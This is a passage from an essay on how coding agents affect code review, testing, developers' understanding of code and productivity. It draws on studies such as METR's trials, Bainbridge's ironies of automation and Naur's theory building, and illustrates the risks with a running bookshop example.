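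How much a team loses by this depends on what the colleague contributed. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird studied review at Microsoft in 2012 by watching 17 employees review code, sorting 570 review comments by type, and surveying 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the most common main reason for doing reviews, chosen by 44% of the programmers. Yet only 14% of the comments concerned defects, mostly small logic errors. Twice as many suggested improvements, such as making the code easier to read. The second most common type was questions and answers about what the change did and why.

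Reviews also had uses that are hard to see in a count of comments. Reviewers learned how parts of the program worked, authors learned better techniques, and the team found out what was changing. Managers wanted more than one person to know each part of the code, and one described using reviews to train "backup developers" for areas that only one or two experts understood.

A colleague who reviews an agent's change still learns about it and can still take over the code later, but may find the change harder to understand. Understanding changes was already the main difficulty for reviewers at Microsoft, who went to talk to the author in person 20% to 40% of the time. The engineer who prompted the agent can say why the shop wanted the change, which reviewers often found the hardest thing to discover, but may be unable to say why the code is written that way. The agent can produce an explanation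 on request, but the reviewer has to check that too.

If an AI reviewer approves the change instead, a team may still catch many defects, but it gets no backup developer, even if the reviewer never misses a defect.

### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

Automated tests check new code and also show when a later change breaks something that used to work. Existing tests are especially useful when an agent changes old code, because their authors wrote them without seeing the agent's work. Tests that the agent writes for its own new code are less useful, because a test can only check for what its author thinks is correct.

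Suppose the bookshop's agent takes "in stock" to mean a stock count above zero. It writes a query on that basis, then a test with three printed books, one of them sold out. The test passes, and it would still pass if the shop had ten thousand e-books, which have no stock count, and the query hid them all. If the agent also adds a test that items without a stock count must not appear, that test will fail when somebody fixes the query.

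In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) tested 11 models on 318 methods from real Java projects. They found that faulty code led models to write more tests that expected the faulty behavior and fewer that exposed it. For example, one method was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they contained the same characters, but it treated them as unequal when the program stored them in different ways. A model given this code wrote a test asserting that the two *should* be unequal.

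Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much a model's own faulty code affects the tests it writes. They collected faulty solutions to short Python tasks from five models, then had the models write tests either in the conversation that had produced the faulty code or in a fresh one containing only the task description. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when written in the same conversation and 25% when written in a fresh one. Describing the task barely helped if the model could also see the code, so the models seem to have based their tests' expected results mainly on the code.

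Both rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults that were hard to expose. They also used mostly small models, so stronger ones may well do better. The difference between the two conditions is more informative than either rate. Line coverage, a common measure of test quality, would not have shown this difference. The tests ran more than 95% of the lines of code on average in both conditions, but a test can run a faulty line and still expect the wrong answer.

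Engineers make the same kind of mistake when they test their own code, because an engineer who has misunderstood the request will usually write tests based on that misunderstanding. On a human team, a colleague then reads both the code and the tests, but with an agent, the review can weaken along with the tests.

### How many defects get through

The number of defects that get past both tests and review is *D*(1 − *t*)(1 − *r*), where *D* is the number of defects in a batch of changes, *t* is the share that tests catch, and *r* is the share of the rest that review catches. If a batch has 100 defects, independent tests that catch 70% leave 30, and a review that catches 60% of those leaves 12. If tests and review each catch only 30% of the defects that reach them, the tests leave 70 and the review leaves 49.

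| Situation | Defects | Tests catch | Review catches | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong checks | 100 | 70% | 60% | 12 |
| Strong checks, triple volume | 300 | 70% | 60% | 36 |
| Weak checks | 100 | 30% | 30% | 49 |
| Weak checks, triple volume | 300 | 30% | 30% | 147 |

These rates are illustrative. In this example, weakening both checks lets through more additional defects than tripling the volume does, and the two changes together let through about 12 times as many defects as before. Tripling the volume triples the defects only if agents make as many mistakes per change as people do. The 30% rate for tests is plausible. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that model-written tests caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even with inputs that triggered the faults and an explicit description of the correct behaviour.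 The 60% rate for review may be too high for human reviewers, given how few of the comments at Microsoft concerned defects.

The calculation also assumes that tests and review fail independently, so that review catches the same share of the defects the tests missed as it would of all defects. This is false if both miss the same defects. In the extreme case, the less effective check catches nothing that the other misses, and the strong pair of checks lets through 30 defects instead of 12, while the weak pair lets through 70 instead of 49. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI checking comes close to this extreme when one model writes the code and a related model reviews it without a separate specification, because the reviewer can then judge the code only against itself.

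People don't fail independently either. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same program without communicating. Their programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if the failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such shared failures partly to programmers reading an ambiguous specification in the same way. So the 12 in the first row is probably too low even for a team that has never used an agent. The comparison depends on how much more alike two models are than two colleagues, or than a model and a colleague.

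### Using agents to strengthen the checks

Defenders of agents can reply that the weak checks in this example aren't inevitable. Agents don't get bored of writing tests, a second model can review every change, the merge rules still apply, and redoing the work takes little effort.

Having agents test more helps if they test differently. Konstantinou and colleagues found that a prompting method that nearly doubled the number of tests from one model still caught fewer faults than tests written from the task description alone. Hiding the code from the model that writes the tests helps more. Zhao and colleagues had a model describe what a faulty method was meant to do, then gave the description, without the code, to the model writing the tests. In the text-comparison example, the new test caught the fault. Agents also write much better tests when they are told what went wrong. In *LLM vs. Human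 Unit Tests* (2026), models given a description of a real fault and its fix wrote tests that caught 20 of 29 faults, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught five. The human tests were written without that help, so the result doesn't show that models are better testers, but it does suggest that agents can write good tests to keep a known fault from returning.

Having a second model review the work adds some independence, though perhaps not much. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written work, a third of them code. Two reviews by the model that had written the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a strong model from another company found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strong outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather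 than a different one. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), reviewing its own drafts helped Codex but not Claude, and some reviews replaced correct code with faulty code.

The best evidence for AI review comes from Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), who gave three Claude models 90 agent-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites, in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*. All 90 had passed the original tests, but stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong. The strongest model at high effort still accepted 45% of the wrong changes, and every other setting accepted at least as many. Shen and colleagues conclude that no setting makes a strong gate. That seems right if AI review is the only gate, but it is quite good as an additional check. The strongest model at high effort rejected 55% of the faulty changes that the original tests had missed, and that model's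 reviews cost about nine cents each on average. Across all models and settings, only 27 of 315 reviews of correct changes were false alarms.

If an AI reviewer caught 55% of the defects that weak tests and weak human review had missed, the 49 defects in the example would fall to 22, and the 147 to 66. Both are large improvements, but still worse than 12. The 55% estimate could be too low or too high. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked, so it may have been reasonable for the models to accept some of them. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that makes an agent tool that includes this kind of review.

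More tests and reviewers therefore solve much of the volume problem and some of the problem of unpredictable weaknesses. They help less when the request was wrong or incomplete from the start. The Claude reviewers could compare the code with the original request, but the bookshop's request doesn't mention e-books. A reviewing model might notice from the rest of the shop's code that e-books have no stock count, as the colleague did, but nothing in the request would prompt it to check. No matter how many defects the models find, the shop still won't have a second person who knows how the filter works.

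Of these replies, only merge rules bear on accountability, because they can require a named person to approve each change. They apply to agents as strictly as to people, but administrators can relax them. By default, GitHub waits for a person's permission before it runs automated workflows on Copilot's changes, because those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that removes the wait, so that developers find out sooner whether the tests pass. Merge rules also can't ensure that the person who approves a change understands the code. Finding out how often people approve changes they haven't really read would require records from actual projects.

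The strongest reply to the complaint that agents misread instructions is that the work can be redone quickly. Willison describes a talk by Jenny Wen, a design leader at Anthropic, who argued that companies design so carefully because spending three months building the wrong thing is a catastrophe. If building takes much less time, they can risk being wrong more often. The RavenDB founder takes more radical approaches for the same reason. An agent that never objects to a bad idea does less damage when the supervisor can see the idea implemented within hours and discard it.

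This works best before the release. Willison says in *Vibe engineering* that being able to undo mistakes matters even more with agents. Version control, which keeps every earlier state of the code, makes it easy to restore the old search page. But it can't recover the e-book sales that the shop loses between the filter going live and somebody noticing that the e-books are missing.

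## Why supervisors may lose the understanding they need

The colleague who noticed that the stock filter hid every e-book knew something about the shop's program that wasn't in the request or the tests. People usually pick up such knowledge by working on the code. If agents do that work, it is unclear how the next reviewer will learn it. Two papers from the 1980s give the best reasons to worry about this.

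### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines how automation affects the people who run industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who in practice watches the machinery and takes over when it fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist, argues that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

Taking over requires skill, and skills fade without use. An operator who was once good at adjusting the process by hand may, after months of watching, overshoot like a beginner. Yet the operator takes over only when something is wrong, which requires more skill than usual. The operator also has to know what the plant is currently doing. People who ran plants by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was behaving.

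A coding agent handles the ordinary changes and leaves the programmer with the faults it can't fix. A programmer who used to write database queries every week may have to debug one after months of writing none, in code they have never read. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. Most of today's supervisors also learned to program by hand. Many worry that this skill is fading, and an experiment by Shen and Tamkin suggests that people who learn with AI may acquire less of it.

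Watching is no easier, and even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approving an agent's actions one by one may work no better. Bainbridge's deeper objection is that a company installs a computer to make certain decisions better than the operator can, then asks the operator to check them. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", since the operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable.

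*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people notice an agent's mistakes. Each of 36 people had an agent write six Python functions. Two were correct, two had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, and two had a fault that the checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic behaviour, but they fixed just 28 of 71 hidden faults. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases they missed. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Few people contributed to that comparison, but it suggests that a single good result may make a supervisor relax. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a fault, so the experiment didn't test Bainbridge's half-hour limit, and staying alert for rarer faults is presumably harder.

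Participants who rated themselves advanced in Python fixed 57% of the hidden faults, while beginners fixed 17%. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. There were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, so the evidence is weak, but it is consistent with the idea that checking code draws on skills people learn by writing it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents also wears down the skills it requires. Some of the paper's evidence comes from other activities, such as essay writing, so the claim is plausible for programmers but not established.

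People who supervise code also have more time than people who supervise an industrial plant. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown for a plant that is simple and cheap to shut down, but an aircraft in flight is a harder case. Code is easy to stop before release. The diff doesn't change while the developer reads it, version control can undo a mistake, and Bainbridge grants that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. After release, the supervisor has less time. If the search page breaks on a Friday evening, customers are already leaving while the supervisor tries to diagnose unfamiliar code.

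A programmer can also stay in practice more easily than a plant operator. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, but expected some readers to find this laughable. A programmer can write the next change without the agent. Agents still make enough mistakes that supervisors regularly practice fixing them. Bainbridge noticed the same effect in plants with frequent alarms, and concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

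But coding agents are in one respect harder to supervise than the machines Bainbridge wrote about. Park and colleagues point out that older automated systems largely carried out goals or instructions people had specified, while coding agents have more freedom to decide how to do a task. The supervisor therefore has to judge the agent's approach as well as its result.

### Naur's theory of the program

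Judging an approach takes a kind of knowledge that Naur (1985) considers the main product of programming. In *Programming as Theory Building*, he calls this knowledge a theory, in a sense borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has the theory of a program knows how the program corresponds to the part of the world it deals with, why each part of the code is the way it is, and where a new requirement fits. They can change the program, and explain and defend the change.

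The bookshop's programmer, for example, knows why the stock filter belongs in the database query. If the shop later wants to hide books that won't arrive by Christmas, the programmer sees that this is the same kind of request and belongs there too. Someone without the theory might filter in the browser instead, with code that passes every test but leaves customers with nearly empty pages.

Naur argues that documents can't fully carry this knowledge, because people can't reduce their sense of which things are alike to rules, just as they can't write rules for why two faces or tunes seem similar. His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written one, and group B wanted to extend it. Group B received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. Several of its major proposals still ignored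 features of the compiler that the documentation discussed at length, and would have ruined the design. Group A spotted the problems instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

This case shows that very good documents weren't enough for one capable team, though they might be enough in other cases. Naur's claim that nobody can rebuild a theory from documents alone seems too strong. But the case explains how a program can decay even when every change works.

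In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that understands it, or has its "theory," breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes apparent only when somebody wants a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A program that agents wrote and nobody studied would already be dead when it was released, though its customers might not notice for years.

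An agent might conceivably hold the theory instead of the supervisor. Naur argues that the theory can't be reduced to rules, but that doesn't exclude a language model, which doesn't work from a written list of rules either. However, only code and notes survive from one session to the next, and by Naur's account these leave out part of the theory.

Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) describes a case in which knowing the code helped an engineer correct Claude's diagnosis of a bug. A user's copy of a tool crashed, and Claude attributed the crash to a function that called itself repeatedly, which can exhaust a computer's memory. Claude rewrote the function, which stopped the crash but also left the tool producing no output. The engineer who had written the tool found Claude's explanation plausible at first, but knew that this function never called itself more than a few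 times. The engineer went back to the original code and found the real cause within minutes. The user's project had two files whose names differed only in capitalization, and the user's computer treated them as the same file. The failing tests would have alerted anyone that Claude's fix was wrong, but somebody who had never worked on the tool would probably have taken longer to find the cause.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested whether writing code helps people understand it. Thirty-five students, academics and developers each wrote one short piece of Java by hand and produced another with an AI chat tool. The researchers then planted errors in both and asked the participants to find them. On average, participants finished 20% faster and found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves. The difference is modest,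 but the pieces were short and participants had seen them recently. Those who relied heavily on the chat tool and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. The loss therefore seems to depend partly on how people use the tool, and an agent makes it easier to stay disengaged.

### Cognitive debt

Suppose the bookshop's team has relied on agents for a year. Every night, a program orders enough copies to bring any book with fewer than five in stock back up to five. It skips e-books only because they have no stock count. Nobody on the team knows this, since an agent wrote the program and the engineer who checked it thought only of printed books. Then someone simplifies the search filter by giving every e-book a stock count of one. The filter works and the tests pass, but that night the program tries to order four more copies of every e-book the shop sells.

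*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes three kinds of debt, and this example would have all three. Technical debt is a weakness in the code that makes it harder to change, here the lack of an explicit check for e-books. Intent debt is the lack of a record of what the software is for and what it must never do. In this case, nobody had written down that the shop doesn't restock e-books. Cognitive debt is the loss of the team's shared understanding. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) describes it as a state in which nobody can confidently explain how a system works or predict what a change will affect.

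An agent could repair the nightly program in minutes, but only if someone knew it needed repair. Storey therefore expects AI to reduce technical debt and the other two kinds of debt to grow. Each of those two also makes the other worse. If the team had written down the rule about restocking, an engineer or an agent might have found the problem beforehand.

Storey saw something similar in a course where student teams built products quickly. By week eight, one team was stuck because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together. One team's experience can't establish that AI was to blame, and Storey grants that developers have always relied on code they didn't fully understand. No single person has to understand a whole system, as long as the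 team collectively does. But Storey considers it new that the gap in understanding can grow so fast and be so hard to notice.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) reviews 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, and finds the same complaint that debt builds up even when the code works and the tests pass. One practitioner wrote that a fault that takes ten minutes to fix when someone understands the system takes four hours when nobody does. Because the review looked for sources that discuss cognitive debt, we can't infer from it how common the problem is. The remedies in the sources include keeping changes small enough to review properly, rotating reviewers, and refusing to merge code that its author can't explain. Storey warns against letting AI write all the explanations, because a team can then have excellent documentation that none of its members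 has thought about.

### The compiler objection

Tavantzis and colleagues define cognitive debt as the gap between what people understand and what their work requires them to understand. By this definition, a team can also reduce the debt by needing to understand less, as programmers have done before.

Until 1954, nearly all programmers wrote in machine language or in assembly, a notation for a processor's individual instructions. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus recalls that they rightly regarded this work as a complex, creative art. Backus (1976) compares many of them to a priesthood guarding its mysteries. The work was also expensive. Backus et al. (1957) report that preparing a problem for a large computer made up about two-thirds of the cost of solving it, and that devising the general plan was often a small job compared with coding it. The FORTRAN compiler was meant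 to do much of that coding.

Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, recalls that programmers at first checked the assembly code their tools produced, but stopped as they came to trust the tools. Few newcomers learned assembly, though a small group of experts kept writing it where speed mattered most, as on game consoles. Similarly, programmers who used libraries of ready-made code didn't need to understand how to sort a list or encrypt a password. This loss of understanding mostly didn't matter, because compilers rarely failed and a few experts were enough, although by Bainbridge's reasoning it should have left programmers helpless when a compiler did fail. Dash thinks agents may repeat the pattern.

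The usual reply is that a programming language's definition specifies what each statement means, and a compiler has to preserve that meaning, so nobody needs to review its output line by line. If the compiler gets the meaning wrong, fixing that bug fixes it for everyone. An English request like "in stock only" has no such definition, so the agent has to guess whether e-books count as in stock.

Trail of Bits makes this reply but supports it with a weak example. Three leading models translated a C function that adds one to a number into Python, and none mentioned that the two languages treat very large numbers differently. C doesn't define the result for those numbers, so the translation is correct wherever C does define one. Trail of Bits also objects that a model may produce different code each time. Haldar answers in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that engineers have always built things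 from unreliable parts. Haldar is right that inconsistency isn't the main problem, since an agent could consistently hide the e-books.

The reply is also weaker than it looks, because people trust compilers largely on their record. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* calls for every compiler to have machine-checked guarantees, which implies that many don't have them yet. People could come to trust agents on their record too, but before then there may be a long period in which agents fail too rarely to keep people alert.

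Suppose a team merges 50 agent-written changes a day, 99% of them are sound, and reviewers catch half of the faulty ones. Over 20 days, five faults get through. If 99.9% are sound but the reviewers have stopped paying attention and catch nothing, one gets through. So better agents can reduce the number of faults that get through even if human review collapses. But if each repair now takes four hours instead of ten minutes, total repair time rises from 50 minutes to four hours. That is still far less than the time needed to read 1,000 diffs, so the team is better off unless the failure itself does serious damage.

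Proofs could weaken the reply further. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make formal verification, the mathematical proof that code meets a specification, much cheaper. A developer would state what the code must do, AI would write the code and a proof, and nobody would need to look at the code. But a filter that hides every e-book can provably meet the specification "show only items with a stock count above zero". A capable agent may ask about e-books, as a good engineer would, but somebody still has to know the answer. With proofs, programmers may be able to stop learning why each part of the code is the way it is, just as most of them stopped learning assembly. Losing track of how the program corresponds to the shop is riskier, because programmers need that knowledge to notice a wrong specification before customers do.

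## What controlled experiments show about speed, waiting and learning

If a team adopts agents and its output doubles, the agents may be responsible, but perhaps the best engineers were the first to use them, or the work got easier. A controlled experiment can separate these explanations. If researchers choose at random who gets an AI tool, the two groups will be alike on average in skill and everything else, so a large difference between them afterwards probably comes from the tool. Researchers can also have each person work both with and without the tool, varying the order. This takes fewer participants because each person is compared with themselves, but what people learn on one task can carry over to the next.

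Most such experiments last an hour or two, which is long enough to time a task or check whether people understand code they have just produced. They are too short to show whether people will still understand that code months later, whether their team is building up cognitive debt, or how tiring it is to supervise agents every day for a year. The bookshop's stock filter would do well in a one-hour experiment because its error appears only months later, when the shop orders extra copies of its e-books.

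### Whether AI makes developers faster

Early experiments found large productivity gains. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarises one in which developers finished a small JavaScript task 55.8% faster with an AI assistant. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, coding assistants increased the number of completed tasks by about 26%, and less experienced developers gained most. But these experiments tested assistants rather than agents. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that every productivity study it reviews examined a code-completion or chat tool.

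METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they had, on average, five years' experience with. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the summary reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had reduced it by 20%.

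*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists possible reasons for the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time cleaning up AI-written code. The agent had limited abilities, and the developers worked alongside it instead of letting it finish alone. The slowdown may also have been slight, since the data were compatible with a slowdown of anywhere from 2% to 39%. A participant who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* warned that citing the result three months later would be a mistake. The tools tested are now about a year and a half old, so the result is best treated as historical evidence.

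METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with a plausible range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include the possibility that AI slowed the developers down.

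METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had probably made recruitment harder by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI saves the most time, which would make its estimates of the time saved too low. The participant in the earlier trial had also held back important or daunting tasks, so the 2025 result may have had the same problem to a lesser degree.

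Agents also made it harder to say how long a task takes, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and found it difficult to report the time they had spent. If a developer writes an instruction in two minutes, answers colleagues' questions for 20 while the agent works, and reads the diff in five, the task took either 27 minutes or seven, depending on whether the 20 minutes count. The shorter figure leaves out any time lost in switching back and forth.

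In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI made developers 6% faster overall. They were 12% faster on tasks they had expected AI to shorten substantially, and the developer who gained most was 25% faster. Developers therefore seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, though these figures also exclude the tasks they held back.

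Agents have improved a lot since then, and they probably now save experienced developers time on many tasks. How much time is unclear, and recent evidence is mixed. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), engineers at a company worked with and without an agent on two separate days. The agent matched or beat manual work on both days for only one task, which called for highly repetitive code. The engineers had little experience with agents. On the second day, the agent's code was closer to the manual code in quality and readability, but most of the gap in functionality remained.

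Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, arrives at a much higher estimate, calculated from company records rather than measured in an experiment. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. If a line of code is worth as much as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents more than double what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Both results could still be right, because an engineer using an agent for the first time on robot software is in a very different position from a researcher at the company that makes the agent. A single figure for the speed of agents wouldn't be very useful to either of them.

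### Why developers misjudge their own speed

At the average slowdown in the 2025 trial, a task that would have taken a developer 100 minutes by hand took 119 minutes with AI. A developer who believed that AI had saved 20% of the time would have guessed that the task needed about 149 minutes by hand. The developers were experienced and were judging work they had just finished, but on average they thought AI had saved them time when it had added time.

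The mistake is understandable because the developers knew roughly how long the task had taken but had to imagine how long it would have taken without AI. Waiting for an AI tool also takes little effort, and people may remember easy work as quick work.

This is a reason to be careful with large self-reported gains. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The same people put the increase in the *value* of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Both answers can be honest, because a researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week, but would never have spent a week on it. For the same reason, an analysis of agent transcripts by METR (2026) treats the time saved on such tasks as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain.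 METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

The survey is still some evidence of a speedup. Someone who works three times as fast does 100 minutes of work in 33. If the respondents were wrong by as much as the developers in the trial, about 39 percentage points, the work would really take 72 minutes, which is still about 1.4 times as fast. This correction is only illustrative, because the error was measured in 16 people using older tools and nobody knows whether it has stayed the same size.

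The trial also provides little evidence about other kinds of self-report. Developers can say that they enjoy the work, or that their attention feels scattered, without having to imagine how the day would have gone otherwise.

### Learning a new library

A developer who finishes quickly may still have to maintain the code, so what they learned while producing it matters. Shen and Tamkin's experiment, which Anthropic published, tested this learning in 52 engineers, most of them junior. All had used Python at least weekly for more than a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once.

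The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Some were randomly given an AI assistant in a sidebar that could see their code and would write the solution if they asked. Then everyone took a quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers had also encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

Those who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on debugging. Anthropic plausibly suggests that this is because the people who coded by hand ran into more errors and had to work out how to fix them.

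From recordings of the participants' screens, the researchers distinguished six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
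| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with a few questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug and check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as those who had no AI, and they took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything. The people who had the assistant do the debugging scored lowest and took longest. But the groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach. Someone curious enough to ask follow-up questions might have scored well in any group, so the table can't show that asking questions causes people to learn.

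The quiz came minutes after the task, so the experiment doesn't show how much either group remembered a month later. The experiment also didn't involve an agent. The assistant could write the whole solution, but it was up to the engineer to ask for it and use it.

### Understanding what an agent wrote

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication with a real agent. The researchers asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variation on tic-tac-toe with a larger board and two moves per turn. Half the students had an agent that edited their files directly. The rest had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The experiment therefore compares an agent with a weak assistant, rather than with no AI.

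The students with the agent finished sooner, and their games met more of the requirements. But they did much worse on questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a particular piece was for. The overall gap was more than 0.8 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect, though it didn't hold for questions about what would happen if the code changed. With the agent, beginners submitted games as accurate as those of stronger programmers but understood them less well, so a teacher or manager looking only at the finished games couldn't have told the two groups apart.

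Next, everyone had 20 minutes to extend their game using only the chatbot. The agent group did slightly better, but Balepur and colleagues found that this group had started from better code. When the comparison allowed for how accurate the first version was, the students who had written their own did better. The agent group's better starting code had roughly offset their poorer understanding of it.

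That counts in favour of agents, at least for the next small change. It doesn't show what happens after 10 such changes, when the program may no longer follow a design that anyone understands. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) cites a more worrying result from Sankaranarayanan. People with unrestricted AI built software as productively as people who used AI with structured support. When both groups later had to maintain software without AI, the unrestricted group failed 77% of the time and the supported group 39%.

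Both tests took away the tool that had written the code. This measures understanding well but is unlike most normal work, since a developer extending agent-written code will usually still have the agent. The results matter most when the agent can't fix a problem or the supervisor has to judge whether its fix is right.

Careful reviewing seemed to help the students somewhat. Those who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly, against 62% for those who accepted changes automatically by sending the next prompt. These groups had only seven and six people, and the careful reviewers already knew more about web programming. They still scored below the average of the students who had used the chatbot. Phrasing requests in terms of code was associated with better understanding than pasting in the task description, which nearly all the agent users did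 at some point.

Unlike METR's developers, who had misjudged their speed, the students who used the agent knew they had understood less. They rated their understanding lower than the chatbot users did, but still preferred the agent. One of them knew that rarely reviewing the changes would be harmful in the long run. A student who had used the chatbot asked what the point was of learning all this when AI could build it. That is a reasonable question for a student doing a one-off exercise for course credit, but a professional who will be responsible for the code next month has a better reason to understand it. The experiment may therefore underestimate how much developers engage with code they have to maintain.

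### What people do while an agent works

In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) looked closely at the wait itself, which none of these experiments did. They first interviewed 12 people who regularly used agents at a large technology company: four software engineers, four designers and four researchers. One said that a run might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour", which made it hard to decide what to do in the meantime.

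Ten of the 12 participants often watched the agent for mistakes. This sometimes helped, as when one noticed an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But mostly they found the agent's running commentary impossible to follow and felt they were wasting time. Eleven switched to other work and seven turned to their phones or social media, sometimes for longer than they meant to. Some tried to plan the next step but had nowhere to put their ideas. A new chat had no context from the work in progress.

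So the researchers built Sidecar, a second chat that sits beside the agent's and can read everything the agent is doing. People can ask it questions or use it to draft their next instruction without interrupting the agent. It also lists ideas to explore and choices the agent has made that the instruction didn't specify. Sixteen people did two tasks of about 15 minutes each, one with Sidecar and one without. Half built small web tools and half made short videos.

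Participants spent 35% of their waiting time on other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. They left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar and in seven of 63 with it. On a scale from one to seven, the median rating for how fragmented their attention felt dropped from 6 to 3, and the rating for progress during the wait rose from 2 to 5. But mental demand also rose, from 2.5 to 5. Some of the extra demand was welcome, because people were thinking about their own task. Some came from working out what the suggestions meant and how they related to the agent's work, especially when one followed another too quickly.

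More mental demand isn't necessarily bad for flow, since waiting alone demands too little to absorb anyone. One participant said the wait went by much more quickly with Sidecar, which sounds a little like the changed sense of time in flow. But Pu and colleagues didn't ask about flow, and the participant who felt caught in a loop of thinking ahead doesn't sound absorbed.

The list of the agent's choices may be more useful than the chat. Six participants noticed an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. In the bookshop, such a list might have included the choice to treat anything without a stock count as out of stock. The programmer would have seen this before the diff existed, but would still have had to remember that the shop sells e-books. One possible drawback is that many participants said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat.

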